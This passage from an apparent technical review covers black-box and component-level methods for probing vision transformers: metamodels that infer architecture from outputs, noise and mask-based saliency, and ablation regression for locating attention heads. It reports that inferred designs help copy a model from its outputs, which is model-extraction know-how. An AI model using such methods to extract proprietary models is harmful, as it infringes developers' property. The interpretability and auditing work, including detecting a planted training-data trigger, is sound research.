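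An outsider rarely knows the training data but usually knows the labels. Li and colleagues therefore trained reference networks on several collections of images that share the same seven labels, such as "dog" and "house", but differ in style. Their method, DREAM, compresses each network's answers to 128 numbers. For each style, a small network called a discriminator learns to recognise the numbers that come from networks trained on that style. The compression step learns at the same time to make the discriminators fail, which should remove traces of the training images. The metamodel then predicts each network's design from the 128 numbers.

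DREAM's average accuracy was between 49% and 52% on convolutional networks trained on a style new to the metamodel, compared with 40% for guessing. Enlarging the reference set from 1,000 to 5,000 networks did not consistently improve accuracy, although it had helped Oh and colleagues. The mismatch in training data probably limits accuracy more than the number of reference networks does.

### The experiment on vision transformers

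Li and colleagues also applied DREAM to ViTs. They trained the metamodel on ViTs that had been trained on photographs and cartoons, then tested it on ViTs trained on sketches. They compared DREAM with six other methods, including the fixed-image method of Oh and colleagues.

| Attribute | Options | Chance | Oh and colleagues' method | Best of the five others | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch size | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 25% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
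| Layers | 2 to 10 | 11% | 16% | 19% | 20% |
| Feed-forward layers | 2, 3, 4 | 33% | 44% | 52% | 50% |
| Attention heads | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 | 17% | 26% | 30% | 31% |
| Activation function | Five functions | 20% | 28% | 30% | 34% |
| Dropout | Yes, no | 50% | 64% | 66% | 69% |
| Optimisation algorithm | Three algorithms | 33% | 51% | 46% | 57% |
| Batch size | 16, 32, 64 | 33% | 54% | 59% | 61% |

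DREAM averaged 47% accuracy over the eight attributes, compared with 42% for the older method and 28% for guessing. Its discriminators added about five points, so most of the gain over guessing came from training the metamodel on two styles at once, which the older method also did here.

The depth result is very unlikely to be luck. All the published percentages for ViTs are multiples of 1/486, so Li and colleagues probably tested 486 networks. DREAM would then have predicted the right depth for 99 of them. If all nine depths were equally common, guessing would be right for 54 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.

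But the predictions are too inaccurate to rely on for a single network. DREAM predicted the wrong depth four times in five and the wrong number of heads more than two times in three. If these errors are independent, it got both right for about 6% of networks, compared with 2% for guessing. For patch size, the grid sweep is better because it measures the parameter directly.

These scores count only exact matches, so they may understate what the metamodel can do. Predicting 9 layers for a network with 10 scores the same as predicting 2. Oh and colleagues found that their metamodels confused neighbouring depths more often than distant ones. If the same is true for ViTs, the method could still tell a shallow network from a deep one.

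Even a partly correct guess can help someone copy a model. In a test on digit classifiers, Li and colleagues used an existing method to train copies of a network from its outputs. The copies reached 45.9% accuracy with a random design, 62.8% with the design DREAM inferred, and 68.5% with the true design.

### More queries or more reference networks

No one seems to have published a direct successor to the ViT experiment. The closest recent work is *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026), which gives a theory of how many queries such predictions need. Suppose that models differ in $r$ independent ways that matter for the prediction, and that a random query has a probability $\rho$ of revealing nothing about any given difference. The probability that $m$ queries miss at least one difference is then at most $r\rho^m$. With $r = 5$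 and $\rho = 0.7$, twenty queries reduce this bound to 0.4%.

However, more queries cannot make up for too few reference models. In a simulation with $r = 10$, there were 1,024 possible types of model but only 100 labelled examples, and the predictions stayed near chance regardless of the number of queries. Helm and colleagues tested the theory on language models and predicted properties such as the topics of the fine-tuning data, not the architecture.

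The ViT attributes in DREAM allow 58,320 combinations, too many for any practical reference set to include. The missing combinations may not matter much, since DREAM's average accuracy dropped by only about one point when Li and colleagues tested it on convolutional networks whose exact combination of settings was not in the reference set.

*Turning Black Box into White Box* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on a synthetic dataset that a developer has released, and predicts the developer's architecture from how the training error changes over time. This method doesn't help an investigator who can only send queries.

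### Designs outside the reference set

A metamodel can only predict values it was trained on. DREAM's options for the number of layers only go up to 10, so it would get the depth of a ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers, wrong no matter how informative the ViT's outputs were. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) also lists unfamiliar architectures as a main limitation of metamodels.

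Oh and colleagues studied part of this problem by training a metamodel on networks with two or three layers of each kind and testing it on networks with four. They left the number of layers out of the score, since "four" was not an available answer. On the other attributes, the metamodel kept 81% of its usual advantage over chance when it used optimised images.

An investigator can test whether the metamodel becomes less confident when the true design is missing from the reference set by leaving out one depth and checking its confidence on networks of that depth. If it is as confident as usual, the investigator can't use its confidence to detect a missing design.

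A better method would give no answer in such cases. In *FBI*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) built one for a related task, recognising a known model even after someone has modified it, for example by compressing it. They used 35 public ImageNet classifiers, including a ViT-B/16. Their method checks whether the unknown network and each known model tend to get the same images right, then returns the closest model, or none if even the closest is too different. They set the threshold so that the method wrongly returned a model in only 5% of cases where the true one was missing from the reference set. With 500 queries that returned only the top label, it correctly identified 91.8% of the networks whose original was in the set.

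Top labels were enough here because Maho and colleagues chose images on which the known models disagreed. They note that the method would not work on classifiers with almost perfect accuracy, which fits the poor top-label results on digits.

Once the investigator has identified the original model, they can read its depth and number of heads from a public configuration file. According to *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), most public ViTs are fine-tuned versions of a few widely shared models, so it makes sense to look for a match among public models before training a metamodel. This will not help with an encoder that a company trained from scratch.

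### Traces of training

A correct guess may depend on how a network was trained instead of how it was built. Outputs certainly contain traces of training. The fixed-image metamodel of Oh and colleagues identified which part of the data a network was trained on with 90% accuracy, compared with 14% for random guessing. Maho and colleagues could distinguish six networks that had the same architecture but came from different training runs. In the ViT experiment, DREAM predicted the batch size and the optimisation algorithm more accurately than the depth or the number of heads, although those attributes had fewer options.

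In the digit experiments, differences in training could not explain the accuracy on depth, because Oh and colleagues combined the settings at random. A shallow network was as likely as a deep one to have any given batch size or training data. The settings of public models are not randomised in this way. If developers train all the models in a family with the same recipe, a metamodel can identify the family from the effects of the recipe alone. This could account for some of the 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet classifiers.

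Research on the internal representations of vision models does not settle whether architecture or training data influences them more. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) finds that architectural family is the main predictor of how similar two models' representations are. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) cites evidence that training data may matter more. Neither result is about the models' outputs.

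The most direct way to test whether a metamodel detects architecture is to run it on networks that have the same architecture but were trained differently. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (Falk, Meynent and colleagues, 2025) describes 250 networks of the ViT-S size, which has 12 layers and 6 heads, trained with different pretraining methods, optimisation algorithms and other settings. Even the more accurate networks gave the same label for only about 77% of test images on average. A metamodel that detects architecture should still predict 12 layers and 6 heads for all of them. If its predictions change with the pretraining method, it is relying on traces of training.

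The investigator should also vary the architecture while keeping the training data fixed. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) is a precedent for this control, since all 35 of its vision models were trained on the same ImageNet images.

### Small reference networks and large targets

The reference ViTs in DREAM had at most 10 layers and were trained on two collections, one of 1,670 photographs and one of 2,344 cartoons. Commercial encoders are much larger and trained on far more images, so the patterns a metamodel finds in small networks may not hold for them.

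Training larger reference networks would take a lot of computing time. Li and colleagues needed about five minutes to train each convolutional network, or 45 days on one graphics processor for 13,000 of them. If each network took a day, the same number would take about 36 years. Existing collections of trained ViTs can't replace these networks either. The ViTs of Falk and colleagues all have the same architecture. *Towards Autoregressive Neural Network Parameter Generation* (2026) uses 160 ViTs with varied designs, but the largest has about 9 million parameters, roughly a tenth as many as a ViT-B/16.

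Testing the metamodel on a few large networks takes much less compute than training thousands of them. An investigator could fine-tune a few large public ViTs to use the same labels as the reference networks, then check whether the metamodel predicts their known designs. The investigator could also train a metamodel on only the smaller reference networks and test it on the larger ones. If accuracy falls as the gap in size grows, a prediction for a much larger commercial model deserves little weight.

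Vision-language models would need a different reference set. DREAM uses the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its labels, but a vision-language model returns text, which depends on its language model as well as its ViT. The investigator would have to train many complete vision-language models, varying the design of the ViT independently of the language model.

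## Finding what the model responds to with noise and masks

An investigator can find what a model responds to in an image by changing the image at random many times and seeing which changes go along with a higher score. The changes can be noise in the pixels or masks that hide part of the image. Both kinds of experiment describe the model as a whole and cannot locate a head or a neuron.

Psychologists developed the noise experiment for people. As *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) explains, an observer sees an image covered in random noise and names its category. Noise that happens to resemble a category makes that answer more likely, so averaging the noise from all trials with the same answer gives a picture of what the observer looks for, called a classification image. This often takes 5,000 to 10,000 trials, according to *Novel Tailored Noise Accelerates Reverse Correlation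 Experiments* (Duwell and Greenberg, 2026), but researchers can run millions of trials on a neural network.

### Reverse correlation

Suppose a model's response to an input $\mathbf{x}$ of $d$ numbers is

$$y = g(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

where the template $\mathbf{w}$ is a vector of length 1 and $g$ can be any function. The investigator draws each entry of $\mathbf{x}$ independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let $s = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ measure how well the noise matches the template, and split the input into a part along $\mathbf{w}$ and a part perpendicular to it, $\mathbf{x} = s\,\mathbf{w} + \mathbf{x}_\perp$. Multiplying by the response and averaging gives

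$$\mathbb{E}[y\,\mathbf{x}] = \mathbb{E}[g(s)\,s]\,\mathbf{w} + \mathbb{E}[g(s)]\,\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}_\perp] = \mathbb{E}[g(s)\,s]\,\mathbf{w}$$

In Gaussian noise, the perpendicular part is independent of $s$, so the second term splits into a product. The perpendicular part averages to zero, so this product is zero. The average therefore points along $\mathbf{w}$ for any $g$ where $\mathbb{E}[g(s)\,s]$ is not zero.

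For example, suppose $\mathbf{w}$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the model returns 1 if $s$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Then $\mathbb{E}[g(s)\,s]$ is about 0.4 and the average is (0.24, 0.32), which points in the same direction as the template and is 40% as long. This is why averaging over yes-or-no answers also recovers the direction of an attention head's value vector.

No real classifier depends on a single template, but the average still means something if the investigator adds the noise to a photograph $\mathbf{a}$. For any smooth function $f$ and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a standard result called Stein's lemma gives

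$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{a} + \sigma\mathbf{z})\,\mathbf{z}] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(\mathbf{a} + \sigma\mathbf{z})]$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is standard Gaussian noise. The right-hand side is the gradient of the score, averaged over noisy copies of the photograph. Someone with black-box access can thus estimate a smoothed version of a quantity that normally requires the weights.

### Where the average fails

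Consider a model that responds to an edge no matter which side of it is brighter, with $g(s) = s^2$. Every noise image has an equally likely negative that produces the same response, so the two cancel and the average is zero. The investigator then needs the response-weighted covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^{\top}] - \mathbb{E}[y]\,I = \big(\mathbb{E}[g(s)\,s^2] - \mathbb{E}[g(s)]\big)\,\mathbf{w}\mathbf{w}^{\top}$$

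For $g(s) = s^2$, the bracket is 3 − 1 = 2. The matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, whose eigenvector is the template up to sign.

With several templates, the plain average is a weighted sum of all of them and may not resemble any of them. The covariance recovers the space that the templates span but cannot identify the individual templates within it. For example, if $y = s_1^2 + s_2^2$ for two perpendicular templates, the response depends only on the length of the input's projection onto their plane, so any other perpendicular pair in that plane predicts the same responses. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek (2003) make the general point in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* that any linear combinations spanning the same space are an equally valid description.

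They also stress that both calculations are rigorous only for Gaussian inputs, which rules out photographs. Removing the correlation between neighbouring pixels in a photograph is not enough to fix this. For example, if the inputs (2, 1), (−1, 2), (−2, −1) and (1, −2) are equally common, the two numbers have mean zero, equal variances and no correlation. A model with the template (1, 0) that responds only when the first number exceeds 1.5 responds only to (2, 1). The average of the inputs it responds to therefore points along (2, 1), about 27 degrees away from the template.

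Sharpee and colleagues replaced the average with a search for maximally informative dimensions. For a candidate direction $\mathbf{v}$, the investigator computes $u = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ for every input and compares its distribution over all inputs with its distribution over those that triggered a response:

$$I(\mathbf{v}) = \int P_{\mathbf{v}}(u \mid \text{response})\,\log_2\frac{P_{\mathbf{v}}(u \mid \text{response})}{P_{\mathbf{v}}(u)}\,du$$

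$I(\mathbf{v})$ is zero if the triggering inputs have the same distribution along $\mathbf{v}$ as the others. If the model has one template, $I(\mathbf{v})$ is largest when $\mathbf{v}$ points along that template, whatever the distribution of the inputs. But finding this maximum requires a numerical search through all possible directions. Sharpee and colleagues designed the method for sensory neurons, whose inputs they estimated to have roughly 100 to 1,000 dimensions, far fewer than the number of pixels in an ordinary image.

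### Templates of convolutional networks

The best-known use of reverse correlation on image classifiers is already several years old and does not include a ViT. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, studied mainly convolutional networks. In the version with two categories, they used the formula from human experiments,

$$\mathbf{c} = \sum_{s=1}^{2}\left(\bar{\mathbf{n}}^{s2} - \bar{\mathbf{n}}^{s1}\right)$$

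where $\bar{\mathbf{n}}^{sr}$ is the average noise on trials that contained an image of category $s$ and got the answer $r$. The result is bright where extra brightness favours answer 2. About ten million trials gave a template for telling 1 from 7.

They used noise alone for all ten digits. They sent a million 28 by 28 noise images to a small network that recognised 99.2% of handwritten digits, then averaged the images that got each label. The averages for 0 to 7 looked like the digits, and the shapes began to appear with 10,000 images. The network labelled most of the noise "8".

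To measure how much the templates contain, Borji and Lin used them as a classifier, giving each test digit the label of the template with the largest dot product:

| Template | Accuracy on digits (chance is 10%) |
|---|---|
| Noise average from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Noise average from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Average training image | 63.1% |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% |

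Logistic regression is close to the ideal case for this method because it scores each class with one weighted sum of the pixels. Its noise averages still classified digits much less accurately than its weights did. One likely reason is that a noise image gets the label "3" only if 3 scores higher than the nine other digits, so the average for "3" mixes all ten sets of weights. These averages didn't look like digits, but they classified better than the convolutional network's averages, so whether a template looks like a digit is a poor guide to its accuracy.

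The accuracies also don't measure how often a template predicts the network's own answer, right or wrong, which is what an investigator wants to know. Borji and Lin came closer to measuring this when they blended a template into real digits. When the template made up a fifth of the mixture, the network gave the template's label 21% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Their most useful result for an auditor is that noise averages can reveal tampering with training data. They put a small cross in the top-left corner of half the zeros in a training set and relabelled those images "1". The trained network was nearly perfect on clean digits, so ordinary testing would have missed this, but the cross's location stood out in the noise averages.

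The method worked badly on ImageNet. Templates made from a million structured noise images had an accuracy of 0.18% for the best network, compared with 0.1% by chance. That network never used 564 of the 1,000 labels, and two other networks gave every noise image the same label. The noise images were also 32 pixels wide, while the networks were trained on images 224 pixels wide.

### Pixels against patches

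Sampling error explains much of this failure. Suppose the investigator subtracts the mean response and averages $y\,\mathbf{x}$ over $N$ queries. The standard error of each entry is about $\sigma_y/\sqrt{N}$, where $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the response. If a linear template accounts for a share $R^2$ of the response's variance, and its $d$ entries are equally large, each entry is $R\,\sigma_y/\sqrt{d}$. For every entry to be three times its standard error, the investigator needs

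$$N = \frac{9d}{R^2}$$

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so even a perfectly linear response requires 1.35 million queries. If the investigator instead shifts the brightness of each patch by its own random number, $d$ is 196 and the same accuracy takes 1,764 queries. With $R^2 = 0.1$, the query counts rise to 13.5 million and 17,640.

Labels alone require more queries, and how many depends on how often the label appears. If half of the noise images get the label, $R^2$ is at most 0.64, and patch noise requires about 2,800 queries. If one in a thousand gets it, this limit falls to 0.011, and patch noise requires about 155,000 queries and pixel noise about 119 million. Starting from an ambiguous photograph therefore makes more sense than starting from pure noise, because the photograph's label changes often.

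Patch noise needs fewer queries because it measures only the sum of the template's entries within each patch. If the model responds to an edge in the middle of a patch, the positive and negative entries cancel and the patch appears to have no effect.

### White noise in vision transformers

Nobody seems to have published a classification image of a ViT or a vision-language model using only the model's answers. In the closest recent work, *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal values. They gave white noise to models in the DINO family, which are ViTs trained on unlabelled images, and recorded the key vectors of the patch tokens in the last layer.

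When the models were given noise images, a few directions in the keys formed smooth waves or grids across the image. The models must have added these patterns themselves, because independent pixels in non-overlapping patches should give each patch an unrelated key. Lin and colleagues calculated what share of the responses' energy recurred across eight noise images. It was 22% for the original DINO and 95% for DINOv3.

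The pattern that noise exposed also matters for ordinary photographs. In the Base size of DINOv3, it accounted for 65% of the variation among patches. Shrinking it let a standard method locate an object in 68.1% of photographs, up from 42.5%.

The same result is a problem for anyone without activation access. If 95% of an encoder's response is the same for every noise image, only 5% can reflect the differences that reverse correlation relies on. This is an inference from patch keys, and the final scores could vary more, but it is another reason to add noise to photographs.

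### Random masks

Hiding parts of a photograph avoids the problem of pure noise, since what remains is still a photograph. The standard black-box version is RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, tested on convolutional networks. It multiplies the image $I$ by $N$ random masks $M_i$, with values near 1 where the image shows and near 0 where it is dark, and gives each pixel $\lambda$ the importance

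$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

where $f$ is the probability of the class in question. This is reverse correlation with masks in place of noise. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the smoothing of the masks, the importance of a pixel is just the average output over the images in which it was visible.

Petsiuk and colleagues made each mask from a 7 by 7 grid, showing each cell with probability one half, then enlarged the grid smoothly and shifted it at random. They used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another. In one example, a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" centred on a black sheep.

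The RISE paper scored its maps by removing the most important pixels first and measuring the area under the curve of the falling class probability, where a lower score is better. On the network ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 and Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients and activations, scored 0.123. Some RISE maps remained noisy, partly because even thousands of masks are a small sample.

RISE is still used as a baseline. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) runs it with 4,000 masks as a control for methods that use the model's internals. If those methods do no better than RISE, access to the internals hasn't helped. Versions of RISE adapted to ViTs still need systematic validation, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026).

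### Regression on the visible patches

A patch is the natural unit to mask in a ViT's input. An investigator who has found the patch size can align the masks with the patch grid, so that each token is either intact or blank. RISE's random shifts would leave many patches partly covered.

Let $m_j$ be +1 if patch $j$ is visible and −1 if it is hidden. The investigator fits

$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{196}\beta_j m_j + \sum_{j<k}\beta_{jk}\,m_j m_k + \varepsilon$$

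where $\beta_j$ is the main effect of a patch, $\beta_{jk}$ is the extra effect of a pair and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. There are 196 main effects and 196 × 195 / 2 = 19,110 pairs. If each patch is visible half of the time, the RISE score of patch $j$ is $\beta_0 + \beta_j$. An irrelevant patch therefore scores $\beta_0$ and not zero, and only differences between RISE scores mean anything.

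Regression usually needs fewer queries than RISE because it subtracts the variation that the other patches cause. Suppose the main effects account for 80% of the variance $\sigma^2$ of the output. With 1,000 masks, the squared standard error of an average is $\sigma^2/1{,}000$. For a regression with 197 coefficients, it is about $0.2\,\sigma^2/803$. An average would need about 4,000 masks to match that. LIME, a popular method, uses regression in much this way. Jain, Salman and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 masks per image and a form of regression that penalises large coefficients (*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, 2022).

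The pairs show how patches combine. Suppose a model reports a face only if it sees both eyes, and another reports one if it sees either eye. With 1 for "face" and 0 otherwise, their outputs are

$$\text{both: } \tfrac14(1 + m_1 + m_2 + m_1m_2), \qquad \text{either: } \tfrac14(3 + m_1 + m_2 - m_1m_2)$$

The main effects are identical, so a map of important patches would look the same for both models. Only the pair term distinguishes them.

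Fitting every pair of patches without further assumptions takes at least 19,307 queries for a single photograph, one for each coefficient. Testing only pairs among the 20 patches with the largest main effects reduces the number of pairs to 190, but it misses patches that matter only in combination. For example, if the model's output is $m_1m_2$, both patches have main effects of zero.

### Blank patches are not neutral

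All of this assumes that hiding a patch removes its information and does nothing else. Jain and colleagues found that this is false for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. With half of the patches blacked out, its predictions shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", as if it were classifying the mask. Removing patches in random order changed its predictions about as fast as removing the ones LIME ranked highest. The removal scores that favour RISE could have the same bias, since they also come from blanking out parts of images given to convolutional networks.

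When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels, ViTs showed less of this bias, but still some. A black patch still produces a token with a position embedding, and the other tokens can attend to it. Preprocessing in the public ViT-B/16 turns black into −1, the lowest possible value, and mid-grey into 0, but a grey patch also produces a token.

Deleting the token works better. Jain and colleagues did this after the model had added the position embeddings, so the remaining patches kept their positions, and the ViT mostly kept its prediction or chose a related class. *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea in a ViT counterpart of RISE, with 1,024 masks derived from the model's activations, each keeping 98 of the 196 tokens. Both methods require changing how the model runs, so someone who can only send images can't use them.

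A black-box investigator therefore has to estimate the bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a ViT that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. Suppose each black patch lowers the logit for "tumour" by 0.02, wherever it is. Hiding 98 patches then lowers it by 1.96, enough to reduce a two-way classifier's probability of "tumour" from 90% to 56%. The regression would assign the same small effect to every patch, including those in the empty corners of the scan.

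A constant effect like this doesn't change the ranking of the patches, and the investigator can measure it on the corners and subtract it. A bias that depends on the pattern of the mask is harder to remove, but repeating the experiment with another fill colour can help detect it. Jain and colleagues tried eight colours on ResNet-50, and the patches that LIME ranked highest under different colours agreed barely more than random choices would.

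Sridhar and colleagues correct the outputs instead. They fit a linear map from the logits of a masked image to the model's prediction on the full image, ideally with a separate map for each fraction of patches hidden. The method needs only logits, and it improved LIME's rankings on the brain scans. But the corrected rankings describe the model together with the map, and an auditor usually wants to know about the model alone. With 1,000 classes, the map has about a million coefficients, so it can easily overfit.

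A vision-language model's answer can depend on the wording of the question as well as on the image. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) replaced 400 image regions with their average colour and asked models what kind of face each showed, with "none of the above" among the options. Qwen2-VL answered "human" every time, while LLaVA-1.5 never did. When the question listed the category names without describing them as faces, Qwen2-VL's rate of "human" answers fell to zero. An investigator should therefore test the exact question with a blank image before interpreting any mask.

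### Two mechanisms with one template

Even perfect estimates of every effect would describe only the function from images to answers, which may not reveal what each attention head computes. Suppose a model adds the outputs of two attention heads to get its score for "face", and this score is $L + R$, where $L$ and $R$ are the evidence in patches over the left and right eyes, respectively.

In model A, head 1 puts all its attention on the left patch and head 2 puts all its attention on the right patch, so they contribute $L$ and $R$. In model B, both heads split their attention equally between the two patches, so each contributes $(L + R)/2$. The total is $L + R$ in both models for every image. Noise gives the same template for both models, with equal weight on the two patches. Masks give the same main effects for both and no pair effect in either.

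The heads nevertheless work differently in the two models. In model A each head specialises in one eye, while in model B the heads are duplicates. If $L = 3$ and $R = 1$, switching off head 1 lowers the score from 4 to 1 in model A, but only from 4 to 2 in model B.

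## Locating parts by switching them off

Switching off a part of a ViT requires component access. Developers and anyone who runs an open model have it, but ordinary users of a commercial model do not. The statistics are much the same as for masks on an image, except that the investigator turns parts of the model on or off instead of patches, and reads only the output. This is enough to distinguish the two face models above, even though they give the same answer to every image.

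### Scoring the parts by regression

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduced a method called COAR, short for component attribution via regression. The investigator chooses an image, switches off a random subset of the parts, records the output, and repeats this many times. Let $x_i^{(r)}$ be 1 if part $i$ was on in run $r$ and 0 if it was off, and let $y^{(r)}$ be the output of that run. With $N$ parts and $m$ runs, COAR finds the constant $b$ and the scores $w_i$ that minimise

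$$\sum_{r=1}^{m}\Big(b + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,x_i^{(r)} - y^{(r)}\Big)^2$$

The score $w_i$ estimates how much part $i$ adds to the output for that image. For classifiers, the output is the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. The margin is positive when the model is right.

Suppose a model has three heads. Heads 1 and 2 both detect ears, and the margin for "dog" goes up by 4 if at least one of them is on. Head 3 detects fur and adds 2. The switches have eight settings:

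| Heads that are on | Output | Prediction from the regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 7 |

If the investigator runs each setting once, a head's score is the average output with the head on minus the average with it off. For head 1, this is

$$w_1 = \frac{4+4+6+6}{4} - \frac{0+2+4+6}{4} = 5 - 3 = 2$$

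Heads 2 and 3 also score 2. The average output is 4 and the scores contribute 3 on average, so $b = 1$.

Switching off one head at a time, by contrast, makes the two ear detectors, heads 1 and 2, look useless. The output falls from 6 to 4 when only head 3 is off, but stays at 6 when only head 1 or only head 2 is off. Predictions based on these single effects have a correlation of 0.5 with the eight outputs, compared with 0.87 for the regression. The regression's predictions are still each off by 1, because a sum of separate scores cannot express "at least one of the two".

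### Results on trained networks

Shah and colleagues tested COAR on random subsets that they had not used to fit the scores. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, with the same share of parts switched off as in the fitting runs.

| Model | Parts | Share off per run | Runs | COAR | One part at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
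| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 weight rows | 5% | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 (language) | 64,512 weight rows | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 | Not given |
| Phi-2 (language) | 55,552 blocks of ten rows | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 | Not given |

A correlation of 0.76 means adding up the scores accounts for about 58% of the variation between runs. The rest comes from interactions between parts and from errors in the estimated scores. The predictions get worse as more parts are switched off. With 10% of the ViT's parts off, the correlation fell to 0.58, or 0.39 for single effects.

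COAR's advantage over single effects was smallest on the ViT, where single effects also take fewer runs, one per part plus one for the intact model. On the ResNet-50, COAR still did better with only 20,000 runs, a fifth of its usual number and close to the 22,721 needed to test each filter once.

Each part in the ViT experiment is one row of a weight matrix, which is much smaller than a head. A single head's query, key and value matrices have 192 rows in total. An investigator who wants to score heads should therefore make each head one switch. With only 144 switches, a few thousand runs would probably be enough.

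Shah and colleagues also used the scores to repair the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions. The model makes mistakes when someone adds a misleading word, such as "taxi", to a picture. For each part, they compared its average score on pictures with and without an added word, using a $t$ statistic much like the one for finding the patch size. They then switched off the 300 parts, 0.4% of the total, that seemed to do the most harm on the altered pictures. Accuracy on new pictures with digitally added words rose from 51% to 89%, without affecting accuracy on pictures with no added word. On photographs of real objects with words attached, it rose from 54% to 86%. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because Shah and colleagues used the scores to choose which parts to remove, and removing them had the intended effect.

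One-at-a-time ablation can also find harmful parts. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) switched off each of the 144 heads in a CLIP ViT-B separately and found that removing a single head could improve image retrieval by up to 1.2%. Removing all the individually harmful heads together improved it further. The method is less reliable for finding useful heads, because another head may do the same job.

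### Heads that hide each other's effect

In the three-head example, heads 1 and 2 are backups for each other. Switching off either one alone does not reduce performance, but switching off both reduces it by 4. The interaction between two parts is the drop from switching off both minus the drops from switching off each alone, here $4 - 0 - 0 = 4$. Testing one head at a time cannot reveal this interaction, however often the tests are repeated.

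Random ablation reveals a backup only if both heads are often off together. If each head is off with probability $p$, independently of the others, head 1's score in the regression is $4p$, because head 1 matters only when head 2 is off. This score is 2 when $p$ is one half, as above, but only 0.2 at the 5% that Shah and colleagues used for the ViT. At a low ablation rate, random ablation is therefore almost as poor at revealing backups as one-at-a-time ablation.

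A higher rate makes the backups easier to see, but it also means measuring the parts in a badly damaged model. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) switched off 75% of the heads in each of 10,000 runs, fitted a regression to 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest. At the 75% rate, each ear detector would score 3.

Recent experiments suggest that this kind of redundancy is common, though its extent varies between models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested vision-language models on images that conflict with their background knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, it identified 21 heads that favour the answer from background knowledge. In 85.5% of the examples where switching off the whole group changed the answer, switching off just one head, whichever it was, did not. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted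 for 60.3% of the group's effect.

The best evidence in vision transformers comes from video. In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) studied four ViT-L video encoders, each with 384 heads. In each of 3,000 trials, they switched off a random quarter of the heads. They then scored each head by the average loss of accuracy in the trials where it was off. After each ablation they retrained a simple classifier on the encoder's output, so a loss of accuracy means that some information had become harder to read from that output.

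Switching off about half of the heads in an encoder called V-JEPA, starting with those with the lowest scores, had little effect on accuracy. Removing the 96 heads with the highest scores lowered accuracy on an action-recognition test by 34.3 percentage points. Removing the 96 heads that attend most locally lowered it by 43.6 points, although many of them did not have especially high scores. Ranking heads by importance therefore does not identify the group whose joint removal lowers accuracy most.

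Removing whole layers one at a time can also understate their combined effect. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) removed attention layers from an image classifier that combines attention with another way of mixing tokens. Removing all six attention layers from the smallest version lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each layer separately.

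### Finding the backups

An investigator who has already found one important group of heads can look for its backups directly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures each remaining head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the known group switched off, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. In the three-head example, removing head 1 raises the effect of head 2 from 0 to 4, while the effect of head 3 stays at 2.

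Gong and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model, with sentences where it must pick the right one of two names. Earlier work had identified three main heads for this task and eight backups. The right name's original lead over the wrong one was 2.57, and switching off the three main heads lowered it by only 0.28. Their ranking put backups above heads that were not backups in 94% of pairs, compared with 60% for a ranking by single effects and 50% for chance. The figure fell to about 40% when they removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, so the result depends on removing the right group.

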